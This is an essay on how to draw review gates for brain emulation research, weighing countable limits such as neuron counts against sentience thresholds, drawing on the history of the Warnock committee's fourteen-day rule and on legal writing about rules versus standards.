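# Countable limits or sentience thresholds: how to draw review gates for brain emulation research

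## What a review gate is and how far brain emulation has come

A brain emulation is a computer model that aims to reproduce the components of a particular nervous system and their causal interactions, at a stated level of detail. Neuroscientists want such models because they could watch every cell at once, switch off one part and see what follows, or try a treatment in software before trying it on an animal. They already run crude models of whole fly brains, and some intend to move on to mice and eventually to people.

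Such a model might one day suffer. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and experts disagree about whether software could have it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, for example, told Gizmodo that inferring experience from a simulation is a category error. If a team wants to run an emulated mouse brain for a month and give it simulated injuries, someone has to say at what point the team needs permission. They have to set that rule before anyone has settled the question of sentience, in words that the team can follow and an official can check.

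A review gate is a stated point in a line of research that researchers may not pass without approval, or may not pass at all. The best-known example is the fourteen-day rule, which forbids laboratories to grow human embryos beyond fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, the groove that marks the start of the body plan. Most of that rule only requires counting days, which makes it a bright line, a limit that anyone can check without judgement. A gate for brain emulation could use a similar limit, such as a number of neurons. It could instead use a sentience threshold, a limit placed where, according to some theory or body of evidence, sentience begins or becomes a serious possibility.

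A limit can be both a bright line and a sentience threshold, because the first term describes how the limit is worded and the second describes why it is set where it is. If a theory tied sentience to something easy to measure, a drafter could write a limit that was both. Drafters have to choose between the two only when officials can't measure what the theory ties to sentience.

### Rules and standards

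Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A lawmaker who writes a rule specifies in advance what is allowed, such as driving at up to 100 kilometres an hour. A standard states an aim, such as "drive safely", and leaves a police officer or judge to decide in each case whether a driver met it. The speed limit is easy to follow and cheap to enforce, because a camera can check whether a driver exceeded it. But speed is a proxy for danger, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the rule is meant to prevent. The limit is therefore over-inclusive, meaning that it prohibits some harmless cases, such as driving at 110 on an empty, dry motorway. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it permits some harmful ones, such as driving at 90 in thick fog. An officer with good judgment would decide both cases correctly under "drive safely", but drivers can't be sure beforehand what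 an officer will think, and officers may disagree.

For brain emulation, an example of a rule is "nobody may run a model of more than 100,000 neurons without approval", and an example of a standard is "nobody may run a model with a realistic chance of suffering without approval". Ordinary officials could apply, check and enforce the neuron limit using records they can obtain. But the limit would treat 100,000 randomly connected model neurons the same as a faithful copy of a brain that size, and it would not cover a faithful copy of a slightly smaller brain. The standard avoids those errors in principle, but a committee would have to decide whether each project's model has a realistic chance of suffering, a question experts have not answered in general.

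Standards also suit questions that come up rarely, because a committee has time to examine each case closely. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. If a gate had to cover only those people, case-by-case review would be quite practical.

Either kind of gate needs a definition of what it covers, and Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer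 would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists what a model needs to count as a minimal emulation. It must cover approximately all the neurons and follow an accurate connectome, a synapse-by-synapse map of which neurons connect to which. It must also include different cell types, treat each neuron as at least a single spiking unit, and run at the timescale of neural spikes. The report's text sets the bar for "whole brain" at 90 percent of neurons, while the website sets it at 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of brain volume. The difference is scientifically trivial, but in a statute it would decide whether a model of 92 percent of a brain's neurons needed approval.

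### What researchers have built

Much of the recent fly work rests on a model that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They took the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 50 million synapses, and modeled each of 127,400 neurons in the same simple way. Every model neuron rests at −52 millivolts. When a neuron connected to it fires, the voltage rises if that neuron's chemical transmitter is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory, in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. The effect fades within milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and affects the neurons downstream in the same way. The team set the strength of a single synapse, the model's only free parameter, at 0.275 millivolts and took the other physical quantities from earlier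 work.

Every cell in this model is silent at rest, so nothing happens until an experimenter switches on some neurons. When the team switched on the sugar-sensing cells, activity reached a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, that happened in 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring. They also tested predictions in live flies, using light to switch on particular cell types. Of the 11 types that the model predicted would lift the proboscis, 10 did. Of all 164 predictions they could test, 91 percent were correct. In the light experiments, the right answer was usually that nothing would happen, so the 84 percent accuracy on the other predictions is probably more informative. The model leaves out direct electrical links between cells, long-range chemical signals and internal states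 such as hunger.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, connected this model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the model's size as over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), gives about 140,000 neurons. The original paper gives 127,400, so there are three neuron counts for essentially the same model. They differ by about a tenth, which would matter only if a legal limit fell within that range.

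The embodied fly works in a loop. Contact with simulated sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. A few output neurons then set the fly's speed and direction or start it grooming or feeding. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes the sensory input. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands from brain to body, while Eon Systems uses a handful. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking. Eon also acknowledges that its staff chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, that the visual activity is "decorative" because it barely affects behaviour, and that learning and hormonal change are largely missing.

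Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, was less restrained. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him calling the result "a real uploaded animal" and adding that nobody knows what its experience is, though the company takes the possibility that it has experience seriously. A critic replied in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* that joining brain and body models was useful engineering but that "uploaded" misdescribed it. A review gate that applied to whatever developers called an emulation or an upload would have covered this fly, but it would miss a more faithful model whose developers described it more modestly.

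The next step came on 3 September 2026, when Google Research and the HHMI Janelia Research Campus released the connectome of a male fruit fly (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). This map, which anyone can download, covers over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals from the eyes to the motor neurons.

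Within days, programmers had connected it to video games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) lists Doom, Super Mario 64, Beat Saber and Minecraft. In software engineer Alex Wormuth's Doom version, each frame drives the model's light-sensing neurons, and the resulting activity moves the player. When the player takes damage, the program sends a "punishment" pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells. According to *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, that pulse alters the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. The article also reports Wormuth's caveats that he has no evidence that the model learns to survive longer and that an earlier version failed its conditioning tests.

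By late September, Webb (2026) could link to a list of hundreds of such projects in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*. Webb thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient but still finds the games distasteful. The Minecraft fly runs in real time on a computer with eight processor cores, and the programmer of the Mario version said that an AI model, GPT Astra, wrote all of her code. The number of projects makes a review gate harder to draft, because the case for individual review assumed a few hundred professionals. No committee could examine every hobby project closely, and most wouldn't warrant it.

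Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said that it was overtrained on one song, fails on others and makes little use of what the fly "sees". In other projects, the programmer trains a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusts the connectome itself until the game goes well, so the fly's wiring becomes irrelevant.

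His other reasons concern what a connectome leaves out. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not each synapse's strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the receiving cell, so modellers guess these, take them from the literature or fit them. The simplest models, including the one by Shiu and colleagues, give every neuron identical properties.

These are good reasons to reject the word "uploaded". They support "not conscious" only if we also assume that a system so unlike a fly's brain in its parts and behaviour can't be conscious. That is easy to accept for a program that has memorised one song. But it is an assumption about consciousness, so no study of connectomes can establish it. It also becomes less convincing as models improve, and neuroscientists are already working to measure the missing quantities that Mineault lists.

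*One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, built with the Allen Institute in the United States and run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has 9 million neurons according to the title of the team's conference paper, or "almost ten million" according to the press release, and 26 billion synapses across 86 brain regions. Unlike the fly model, it includes the neurons' branches and the electrical signals that travel along their membranes. But a mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so the simulation covers some 13 percent of it. It also lacks a true wiring diagram. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is a cubic millimetre, so the team built the simulated cortex from databases of cell types and connections.

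Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a still larger model from 2024, in which researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. They used 14,000 graphics processors and ran the model at 1/120 of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

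The Fudan simulation has the most neurons of these models, followed by the mouse cortex model and then the fly models. The order reverses for fidelity of wiring, and the mouse cortex model has the most detail within each neuron. A limit on neuron count alone would have stopped the Fudan team first, although their model is arguably the least brain-like.

### What the next models would take

Brain emulation research mainly lacks data. Zanichelli and colleagues report the neuron counts of five animals and what researchers have mapped and recorded in each.

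| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Activity recorded from single cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, about ten datasets | about half of the nervous system |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | about 80 percent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for both sexes | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex | about a million neurons |
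| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex | small samples in clinical settings |

The summary sheet for the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), gives rough forecasts. Emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, including flies, small fish and bees, could arrive within the decade for low hundreds of millions of dollars. A mouse emulation would cost a billion dollars or more, and its builders would probably have to extrapolate from partial recordings because of physical limits on recording a whole mammalian brain. An international coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project, with at least ten billion dollars, could produce a human emulation in about a decade or more.

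These figures deserve some caution because they come from people who want the field to grow. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Shiu, a co-author, holds equity in Eon. Cost estimates are also changing quickly. Asimov Press cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with human proofreading alone costing 7 to 21 billion dollars. Asimov Press argues that newer methods could complete the whole project in about five years for 100 million dollars.

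Eon Systems is working to a much shorter schedule and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, The Decoder reports. On the evidence above, whatever it produces by then will lack a complete mouse connectome and so fall short of a minimal emulation, though the company may well call it one. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave ethics out of their report. Eon is drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, and plans to invite comments on it. One of the definitions available to people drafting a review gate may therefore come from a company subject to that gate.

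## How the Warnock committee arrived at fourteen days

The Warnock committee had to draft the fourteen-day rule before anyone had settled what we owe an embryo. It also took many of its facts from a scientist in the field it was regulating, and the drafters of a review gate for brain emulation will probably have to do the same.

In July 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory dish. The technique left laboratories with live embryos that nobody planned to place in a womb, and no British law limited what scientists could do with them. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and a developmental biologist. Two years later the committee recommended the fourteen-day limit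 in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984). *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs the decision from committee papers stored in a government repository in Lancashire, and from interviews with Warnock and Jenny Croft, one of the committee's secretaries.

### An American precedent

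A US government board had proposed a fourteen-day limit before the Warnock committee began its work. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare considered whether the federal government should fund research on IVF. The board concluded that a human embryo deserves profound respect but not the full rights of a person. It accepted research on embryos on several conditions, including that no laboratory keep an embryo alive more than fourteen days after fertilisation, the stage at which the board considered implantation in the lining of the womb normally complete. The department never acted on the advice, and the board ceased to exist in 1980.

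The American board tied fourteen days to the end of implantation, while the British rule ties the same number to the primitive streak. The number's reputation probably made it easier for the British committee to agree on, without being the only reason for it. The minutes of the committee's December 1983 meeting, which Franklin quotes, record that some members suggested fourteen days because they felt that scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. The British Medical Association had proposed it too. But the committee had spent most of its previous meeting on the science and control of embryo research, and members could point to several things that happen in an embryo at about two weeks.

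### The points on offer

Witnesses proposed limits all the way from a complete ban to several weeks.

| Stage | Days after fertilisation | Who favoured a limit there |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilisation | 0 | Opponents of all embryo research, including three committee members |
| Implantation begins | about 6 | Some groups that gave evidence |
| Implantation ends | 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
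| Primitive streak appears, last chance of identical twins | 14 or 15 | British Medical Association (at 14 days) |
| First neural development | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Neural tube begins to close | 22 to 23 | Some of those who thought that only pain mattered |
| Nervous system begins to work | unknown in 1984, probably much later | Others who thought that only pain mattered |

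The last two rows come from what the committee called the strictly utilitarian view, which sets a sentience threshold with a safety margin. Its supporters argued that if an embryo can't feel pain, its treatment doesn't count in the balance of benefit and harm, so research can continue until the nervous system starts to form or starts to work. To rule out any chance of pain, they would subtract a few days from whichever date they chose.

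The committee pointed out that nobody knew when the nervous system starts to work, so that date could not serve as a limit. But the neural tube, the forerunner of the spinal cord, begins to close on a known day. Subtracting a few days from that would have given a limit of about 19 or 20 days, as easy to count as fourteen. The Home Office's chief inspector suggested twenty days, and Croft replied that the committee's limit would probably be much earlier.

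The committee had a moral reason for the fourteen-day limit as well as a practical one. In the foreword to their report, members wrote that even a perfect calculation of harms and benefits could not show whether a procedure was right, because people have strong feelings about the procedure itself. Utilitarian philosophers objected to this. Peter Singer held that a being that can't feel anything has no interests for a researcher to harm. R. M. Hare complained that the committee had deferred to people's feelings instead of working out whom the research would help or hurt.

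If they are right, a ban that starts on day fourteen protects no embryo from harm and stops us from learning whatever later research might have shown. In 1984, however, the ban prevented almost no research, because laboratories could not keep embryos alive that long. The charity Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* gives five to six days as the longest that human embryos had survived in a laboratory before 2016, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) gives about seven. A utilitarian could have accepted the limit as pointless but harmless, at least until laboratories could keep embryos alive for fourteen days.

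On the other side, three members of the committee, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, wanted no experiments on embryos at all. They agreed with their colleagues that science can't settle when a person comes into existence, but they objected because of the embryo's potential. In the right environment, they argued, it will develop into someone whom everybody regards as a person, while an egg or a sperm on its own will not. They concluded that it is wrong to create an embryo and then deliberately destroy it.

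Some supporters of research replied that an embryo has no potential if nobody is going to place it in a womb. This is a weak reply, since the embryo lacks a future only because somebody has decided not to give it one. The majority argued more convincingly that an embryo's potential to become a person entitles it to some protection, but less than a person gets. They gave the embryo a "special status" and allowed research that could not be done in any other way.

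No date could have satisfied the three dissenters, or anyone else who thought of the embryo's status as all or nothing. UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report* records a House of Lords debate on 31 October 1984 in which the Marquess of Reading said that the morality of experiments depended on the nature of the embryo, and that they were justified if it was not a person with a right to life. On that view, a limit at two weeks makes sense only if the embryo becomes a person at two weeks. The committee never claimed that it does; members declined to say when life or personhood begins and asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo.

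### Anne McLaren and the meetings of late 1983

The committee devoted its whole meeting on 9 November 1983 to embryo research, starting with a tally of letters from the public. According to Franklin, eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected specifically to experiments on embryos. Warnock, the chair, had privately told the secretariat that she had no objection to such experiments at any stage. Croft thought she nevertheless accepted the need for controls, and probably for a cut-off point, because public feeling was so strong.

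A briefing paper offered three possible limits: five or six days, when implantation begins; eleven or twelve, when it ends; or fourteen. It warned that people who proposed a cut-off tended to base it on how long scientists could currently keep an embryo alive. The paper called such limits "somewhat arbitrary" because a technical breakthrough could remove the reason for them. A limit meant to last had to be based on some difference in the embryo itself.

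Anne McLaren, the committee's most senior scientist, directed the Medical Research Council's Mammalian Development Unit and wrote the committee a discussion paper called "Where to Draw the Line?". Nobody has found a copy, but Franklin, citing the historian Duncan Wilson, thinks it highly probable that the committee's whole strategy rested on McLaren's account of development.

A two-page annex surviving among the papers is probably based on McLaren's paper. It explains that a fertilised egg divides into a ball of cells, most of which form the placenta and membranes, and that the fetus develops from a small plate of cells called the embryonic disc. The annex calls these cells "the embryo proper", and four of its twelve drawings show the disc forming. A reader could easily conclude that an embryo in its first days is mostly material for a placenta, and that what people care about appears later.

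The biology was sound, but the way it was presented also influenced the moral argument. Opponents of the eventual legislation attacked the distinction between a "pre-embryo" and an "embryo proper", with some justification. Most early cells become placenta, but this doesn't show that researchers may use the whole embryo before the disc forms, or that they must stop afterwards.

Croft remembered a different argument persuading most of the committee that fourteen days was "as good a cut-off point as any". Until the primitive streak forms on the disc, nobody can tell how many individuals there will be. Usually one streak appears. Occasionally there are two, which can become identical twins, and sometimes there are none, in which case no fetus develops.

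The committee agreed on fourteen days at its December meeting. The minutes recorded the limit as the completion of implantation or fourteen days after fertilisation, and noted that the text should also refer to the primitive streak. In the report published in July 1984, the recommendation mentioned only the fourteen days, and the biology appeared in the explanation instead.

Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members supported research on embryos up to fourteen days. Four of the thirteen objected to creating embryos specifically for research, so only nine supported the embryo research recommendations in full.

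### Why days and not a stage

The Department of Health & Social Security report describes development as continuous, with no part more important than another, because an embryo that misses any stage stops developing. So there is no single stage after which laboratories should obviously stop. Two sentences later, the report still calls for "some precise decision" to calm public anxiety.

The committee reasoned that people object to embryo research because each embryo is a potential human being. The embryo's individual development begins when the primitive streak forms, which most authorities put at about fifteen days. A limit around that time would also suit those who wanted research to stop at the end of implantation. The committee therefore recommended a limit of fourteen days, slightly before the streak forms.

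The committee set its limit in days rather than at the appearance of the primitive streak. Warnock explained why in a 2008 interview with Franklin and the biologist Martin Johnson. If the limit were a stage of development, she said, another scientist might argue that a different stage mattered more, or a researcher might claim that a particular embryo was developing late and had not reached the stage yet. The committee wanted a limit for which "you could count the days on the calendar". Certainty mattered all the more because the committee was proposing a criminal offence, and scientists ought to be able to know in advance what would break the law.

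A limit counted in days was also easy to enforce. Under the committee's proposals, applicants for a research licence would have to state how many days they meant to keep embryos alive. Inspectors would have access to the laboratory's records and could check compliance by comparing two dates, without knowing any embryology.

Counting days works for human embryos because they develop at roughly the same speed, which makes an embryo's age a good proxy for its stage. The speed of a brain emulation depends partly on the computer running it. The Fudan University simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, and a limit of fourteen days' running time would allow more simulated brain activity if the same model ran on a faster computer.

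### What Warnock conceded

Critics of the rule say that the number is arbitrary, and Warnock partly agreed. In 2017 she said that it had not been chosen at random but could have been slightly different, and that the law needs certainty. In the 2008 interview she had said that the committee never claimed that an embryo is completely different after the limit. How much she conceded depends on which of three claims is at issue: that the law needed some limit, that the limit should fall at around two weeks, or that it should fall on day fourteen exactly.

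Warnock continued to believe that the law needed a limit. The committee found that people with very different moral views still wanted there to be "some barriers that are not to be crossed". In his introduction to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics document, the health-law professor Jonathan Montgomery adds some reasons for having a limit, wherever it is set. With a fixed limit, the regulator knows which projects it may never approve, however valuable they are, and only Parliament can change the limit. In the 1990 debates, the limit also allowed ministers to assure worried members that voting for research on very early embryos did not mean voting for experiments on beings that might feel something.

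She also still held that the limit should fall at around two weeks. Implantation has ended by then, the primitive streak is about to appear, and neural development is still a few days off, so someone who cares about any of these can accept a limit there. Montgomery notes that lawmakers don't need to agree on why a limit is right, and may even support it for incompatible reasons. Two weeks is therefore a good compromise, but each reason still has to withstand criticism, and the one about twins is harder to defend than it looks.

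The 1984 report mentions twinning only in its description of the biology. In the later parliamentary debates, supporters of the limit argued that an embryo that could still split into two is not yet a particular individual, so research on it wrongs nobody. An obvious objection is that the number of people a research embryo might have become shouldn't matter, because it will never become any. The committee recommended that no embryo used in research should ever be placed in a womb.

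The argument still holds despite this objection, because it concerns what the embryo is on day ten, not what will happen to it. If someone says that each embryo is already an individual with a right to life, it's fair to ask which individual has that right when the embryo can still become two. But this answers only opponents who rely on individuality. The three dissenters relied on potential, and an embryo that might become twins has at least as much potential as one that won't. Twinning is also irrelevant to people who care about sentience. Implantation is hard to use as a laboratory limit because, as Montgomery observes, an embryo in a dish never implants. "The end of implantation" could then only mean the day when implantation would have ended in the womb.

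Warnock conceded that the choice of the exact day was arbitrary. The committee's own figures put the appearance of the primitive streak at fourteen or fifteen days, and no difference between an embryo at day thirteen and one at day fourteen would matter to anyone's argument, so a thirteen-day limit would have served the same purposes. Drafters face the same choice when they set a speed limit, since 95 kilometres an hour might be as defensible as 100, but the sign has to show one number.

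Croft went further than Warnock. She told Franklin and Johnson that there isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special, and that fourteen days was not an intellectually justifiable position in the long run. Her criticism applies to any limit around two weeks, and she is right that no fact about embryos forces anyone to accept one. But the committee had reasons for setting the limit around then, even if people can reasonably reject them. Only the choice of fourteen days over neighbouring days was arbitrary, because the committee had almost no reason for it.

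### How Parliament worded the limit

Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* six years after the report, and it brought back the primitive streak. Section 3 forbids anyone to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence, and no licence can authorise keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The law treats the streak as having appeared no later than the end of fourteen days, starting with the day on which the egg and sperm are mixed and not counting any time the embryo spends in frozen storage.

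Lawyers call this a deeming provision, meaning that the law treats something as true whether or not it is. If an embryo develops slowly and has no streak on day fifteen, its keeper can't use that as a defence, because in law the streak appeared by the end of day fourteen. This deals with Warnock's worry about late developers. Parliament could state a biological reason for the limit and still let inspectors enforce it by counting days.

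The provision can shorten the fourteen-day limit but not extend it. If the primitive streak appears on day thirteen, the ban applies from that moment, and the laboratory has to look at the embryo to know whether it has appeared. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), therefore describes the limit as fourteen days or the primitive streak, if earlier. Montgomery thinks "primitive streak rule" would strictly be the better name. The HFEA has since recommended that the government extend the limit.

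The Act also contains both kinds of review gate. Researchers need approval to proceed before the limit, when the regulator can weigh the value of each project, and may not proceed at all after it. The fourteen-day limit is therefore not the only protection for embryos, because the licensing system covers even a one-day-old embryo. A drafter copying this for brain emulation could require a licence for every model above a modest size and keep the absolute ban for a much later point. The drafter could base the ban on a feature that some theory ties to sentience, and deem that feature present in any model above a certain number of neurons.

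Even a count of days needs careful wording. The committee recommended a limit of fourteen days after fertilisation, while the Act originally counted the day of mixing as the first day. For egg and sperm mixed on 1 March, the committee's limit fell at the end of 15 March and the Act's at the end of 14 March. The Act's starting point also turned out to be too narrow, because scientists can make an embryo by cloning, without mixing egg and sperm. Parliament later changed the wording so that the fourteen days start on the day the process of creating the embryo began.

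## Choosing a limit that can be counted and checked

Parliament had to correct its count of days, but inspectors only had to compare two dates. A drafter who wants an equally simple check for brain emulation has to decide whether a countable limit is worth the mistakes it brings, and then find something to count.

### Why lawmakers accept rules that misfire

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules and standards by their cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to work out the details in advance. Standards cost more each time someone uses them, because people have to work out what a standard requires before they act and an official has to do so again afterwards. The case for a rule therefore grows with how often the question comes up, and the hundreds of amateur projects built on the fly connectome strengthen it.

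Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as a law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. A student with a downloaded connectome can check it against a neuron limit in a minute, but probably won't commission an opinion on whether a model built from it might suffer. Part of Kaplow's argument applies less well to review gates, because he has in mind standards whose meaning is settled only after people have acted, whereas a review committee would decide before the model ran. Developers would still have to judge whether they needed to apply, and for hundreds of hobbyists that would be the main difficulty.

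Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, thinks supporters of rules often overstate their predictability, and he defends rules on other grounds. He describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even when it defeats its own purpose. An official who made exceptions in those cases would be treating the rule as advice. One of his examples is an American law that set a filing deadline of "before December 31", which was obviously a drafting mistake. The Supreme Court applied the deadline as written and ruled that people who filed on 31 December were late.

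The Court's approach, though it looks perverse, guards against officials' mistakes. Officials who may depart from a rule whenever it seems silly will sometimes misjudge what is silly, so Schauer compares the mistakes that a rule causes with the mistakes that officials would make without it. He imagines a police officer who wants to bug a suspect without the court order that the law requires. The officer may be right that it would do more good than harm in this case, but Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer decide. A team that has spent years building a mouse emulation is in a similar position when it considers whether the mouse can suffer, and a neuron limit removes that decision from the team.

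In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) presents rules as a way of dividing power among decision-makers. If Parliament sets a numerical limit, it decides which models need approval, whereas a standard leaves that decision first to developers, who choose whether to apply, and then to a committee.

Some projects will end up on the wrong side of the limit. In a review of the book, DeCew explains that Schauer doesn't consider a rule defective merely because it is over- or under-inclusive. A misfit raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. But officials can make an exception to a rule more easily than they can extend it to cases it doesn't mention. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Someone who admits a guide dog seems to be claiming less authority than someone who reads the rule as covering bears and pigs. Officials could likewise let through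 an obviously harmless model above a neuron limit without much complaint, but they would find it much harder to stop a worrying model just below the limit, because its developer had obeyed the law. Their discretion would then mostly correct mistakes that inconvenience researchers, while mistakes that might hurt a model would remain.

Schauer thinks a middle position describes American law fairly well. In this position, judges look quickly for anything badly wrong with the result a rule gives, then follow the rule unless they find a very strong reason to set it aside. A review gate could work the same way, though developers above the limit would then look for such a reason.

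### An invented example

This example uses invented figures to illustrate how accurate a committee's judgement would have to be to work better than a crude numerical limit. The figures are not estimates for real projects.

Suppose developers propose 200 projects, of which 20 involve sentient systems. A countable rule stops 14 of those 20, but it also wrongly stops 36 of the 180 harmless projects. Reviewers who applied a sentience standard perfectly would stop 18 of the 20. They would still miss 2 and wrongly stop 18 harmless projects, because the evidence itself is sometimes misleading.

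Now suppose that real reviewers reach the opposite verdict from a perfect reviewer in a random fraction *e* of cases. They stop 18 × (1 − *e*) of the 18 sentient systems that a perfect reviewer would stop, and 2*e* of the 2 that a perfect reviewer would let through. In total, they stop 18 − 16*e* sentient systems and miss 2 + 16*e*.

The same reasoning applies to the 180 harmless projects. Reviewers stop 18 × (1 − *e*) of the 18 that a perfect reviewer would have stopped, plus 162*e* of the other 162, for a total of 18 + 144*e*.

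The standard misses fewer sentient systems than the rule if the error rate *e* is below 25 percent (2 + 16*e* < 6). It wrongly stops fewer harmless projects than the rule if *e* is below 12.5 percent (18 + 144*e* < 36).

| | Sentient systems missed | Harmless projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Countable rule | 6 | 36 |
| Standard, no reviewer error | 2 | 18 |
| Standard, 12.5 percent error | 4 | 36 |
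| Standard, 20 percent error | 5.2 | 46.8 |
| Standard, 25 percent error | 6 | 54 |

If the error rate is below 12.5 percent, the standard catches more sentient systems and stops fewer harmless projects. Above 25 percent, it does worse on both. Between those rates, it catches more sentient systems but also stops more harmless projects, so the choice depends on how bad each mistake is. At 15 percent, the standard is the better choice if missing a sentient system is more than 2.25 times as bad as stopping a harmless project. At 20 percent, missing one would have to be more than 13.5 times as bad.

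The calculation assumes that reviewers err equally often in both directions. A committee that hears mainly from developers might err mostly in their favour. If it wrongly approved a fraction *e* of the projects it should stop, and made no other mistakes, it would miss 2 + 18*e* sentient systems. The rule would then catch more sentient systems than the standard if *e* were above about 22 percent, but the standard would hold up fewer harmless projects whatever the value of *e*.

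It also assumes that developers don't respond to the rule. If the developers of 4 of the 14 sentient systems redesigned them to fall under the limit, the rule would miss 10 instead of 6. The standard would then catch more sentient systems than the rule unless reviewers were wrong at least half the time.

Nobody knows how often such a committee would err. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, considers putting emulations under the review boards that already oversee research on people and animals. He cites several studies which found that we lack workable criteria even for judging how well the existing boards do their job. A board that approves a drug trial can eventually learn whether the drug harmed patients. Reviewers of emulations would have less evidence to learn from and couldn't easily improve with practice, because they may never find out whether an emulation they approved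 suffered.

### Six quantities an inspector could read

Whether a real limit would catch 14 sentient systems in 20, or 4, depends on what it counts.

| Quantity | What an inspector could read | An easy way round it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source species | Where the wiring and cell data came from | Blend data from several species | How much of the brain the model contains, and how faithfully |
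| Neuron count | The number of units in the model's files | Split the model into linked programs | How the neurons are wired, and which part of the brain they form |
| Completeness | Neuron count as a share of the source brain's | Leave out a region | Large pieces of large brains |
| Level of detail | Time step, parts per neuron, cell types | Drop one listed feature | Simple models, if simple models can suffer |
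| Simulated running time | Steps run, multiplied by the time each represents | Start another copy | Short but intense suffering |
| Connection to a body | Links to simulated or physical senses and muscles | Play back recorded sensations | Suffering without a body |

A limit is hard to evade when developers can get under it only by giving up something they want. A company that wants a faithful emulation of a mouse brain would sacrifice accuracy by deleting a tenth of its neurons, but would lose very little by dividing the emulation between two programs that exchange signals. The drafter can prevent the second kind of evasion by counting neurons across all connected programs.

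Source species is easy to check today because few complete wiring diagrams exist. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) counts only eleven, all of worms and flies. A species limit would also let the drafter use what biologists know about an animal's capacity for pain. But the mouse cortex model on the Fugaku supercomputer came from databases, not from one mouse's wiring diagram, and a modeller who added data from rats could argue that the model belonged to no species. A species limit would also treat a model of a few hundred human neurons as human.

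Neuron count gives an inspector a single number, but it can be badly misleading. Schons mentions a 2021 Japanese simulation of the human cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and helps coordinate movement. The cerebellum has 68 billion neurons, almost four fifths of the human total, yet doctors have described people born without one who were plainly conscious. Any neuron limit low enough to stop an emulation of a whole mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would also stop a model of the human cerebellum alone.

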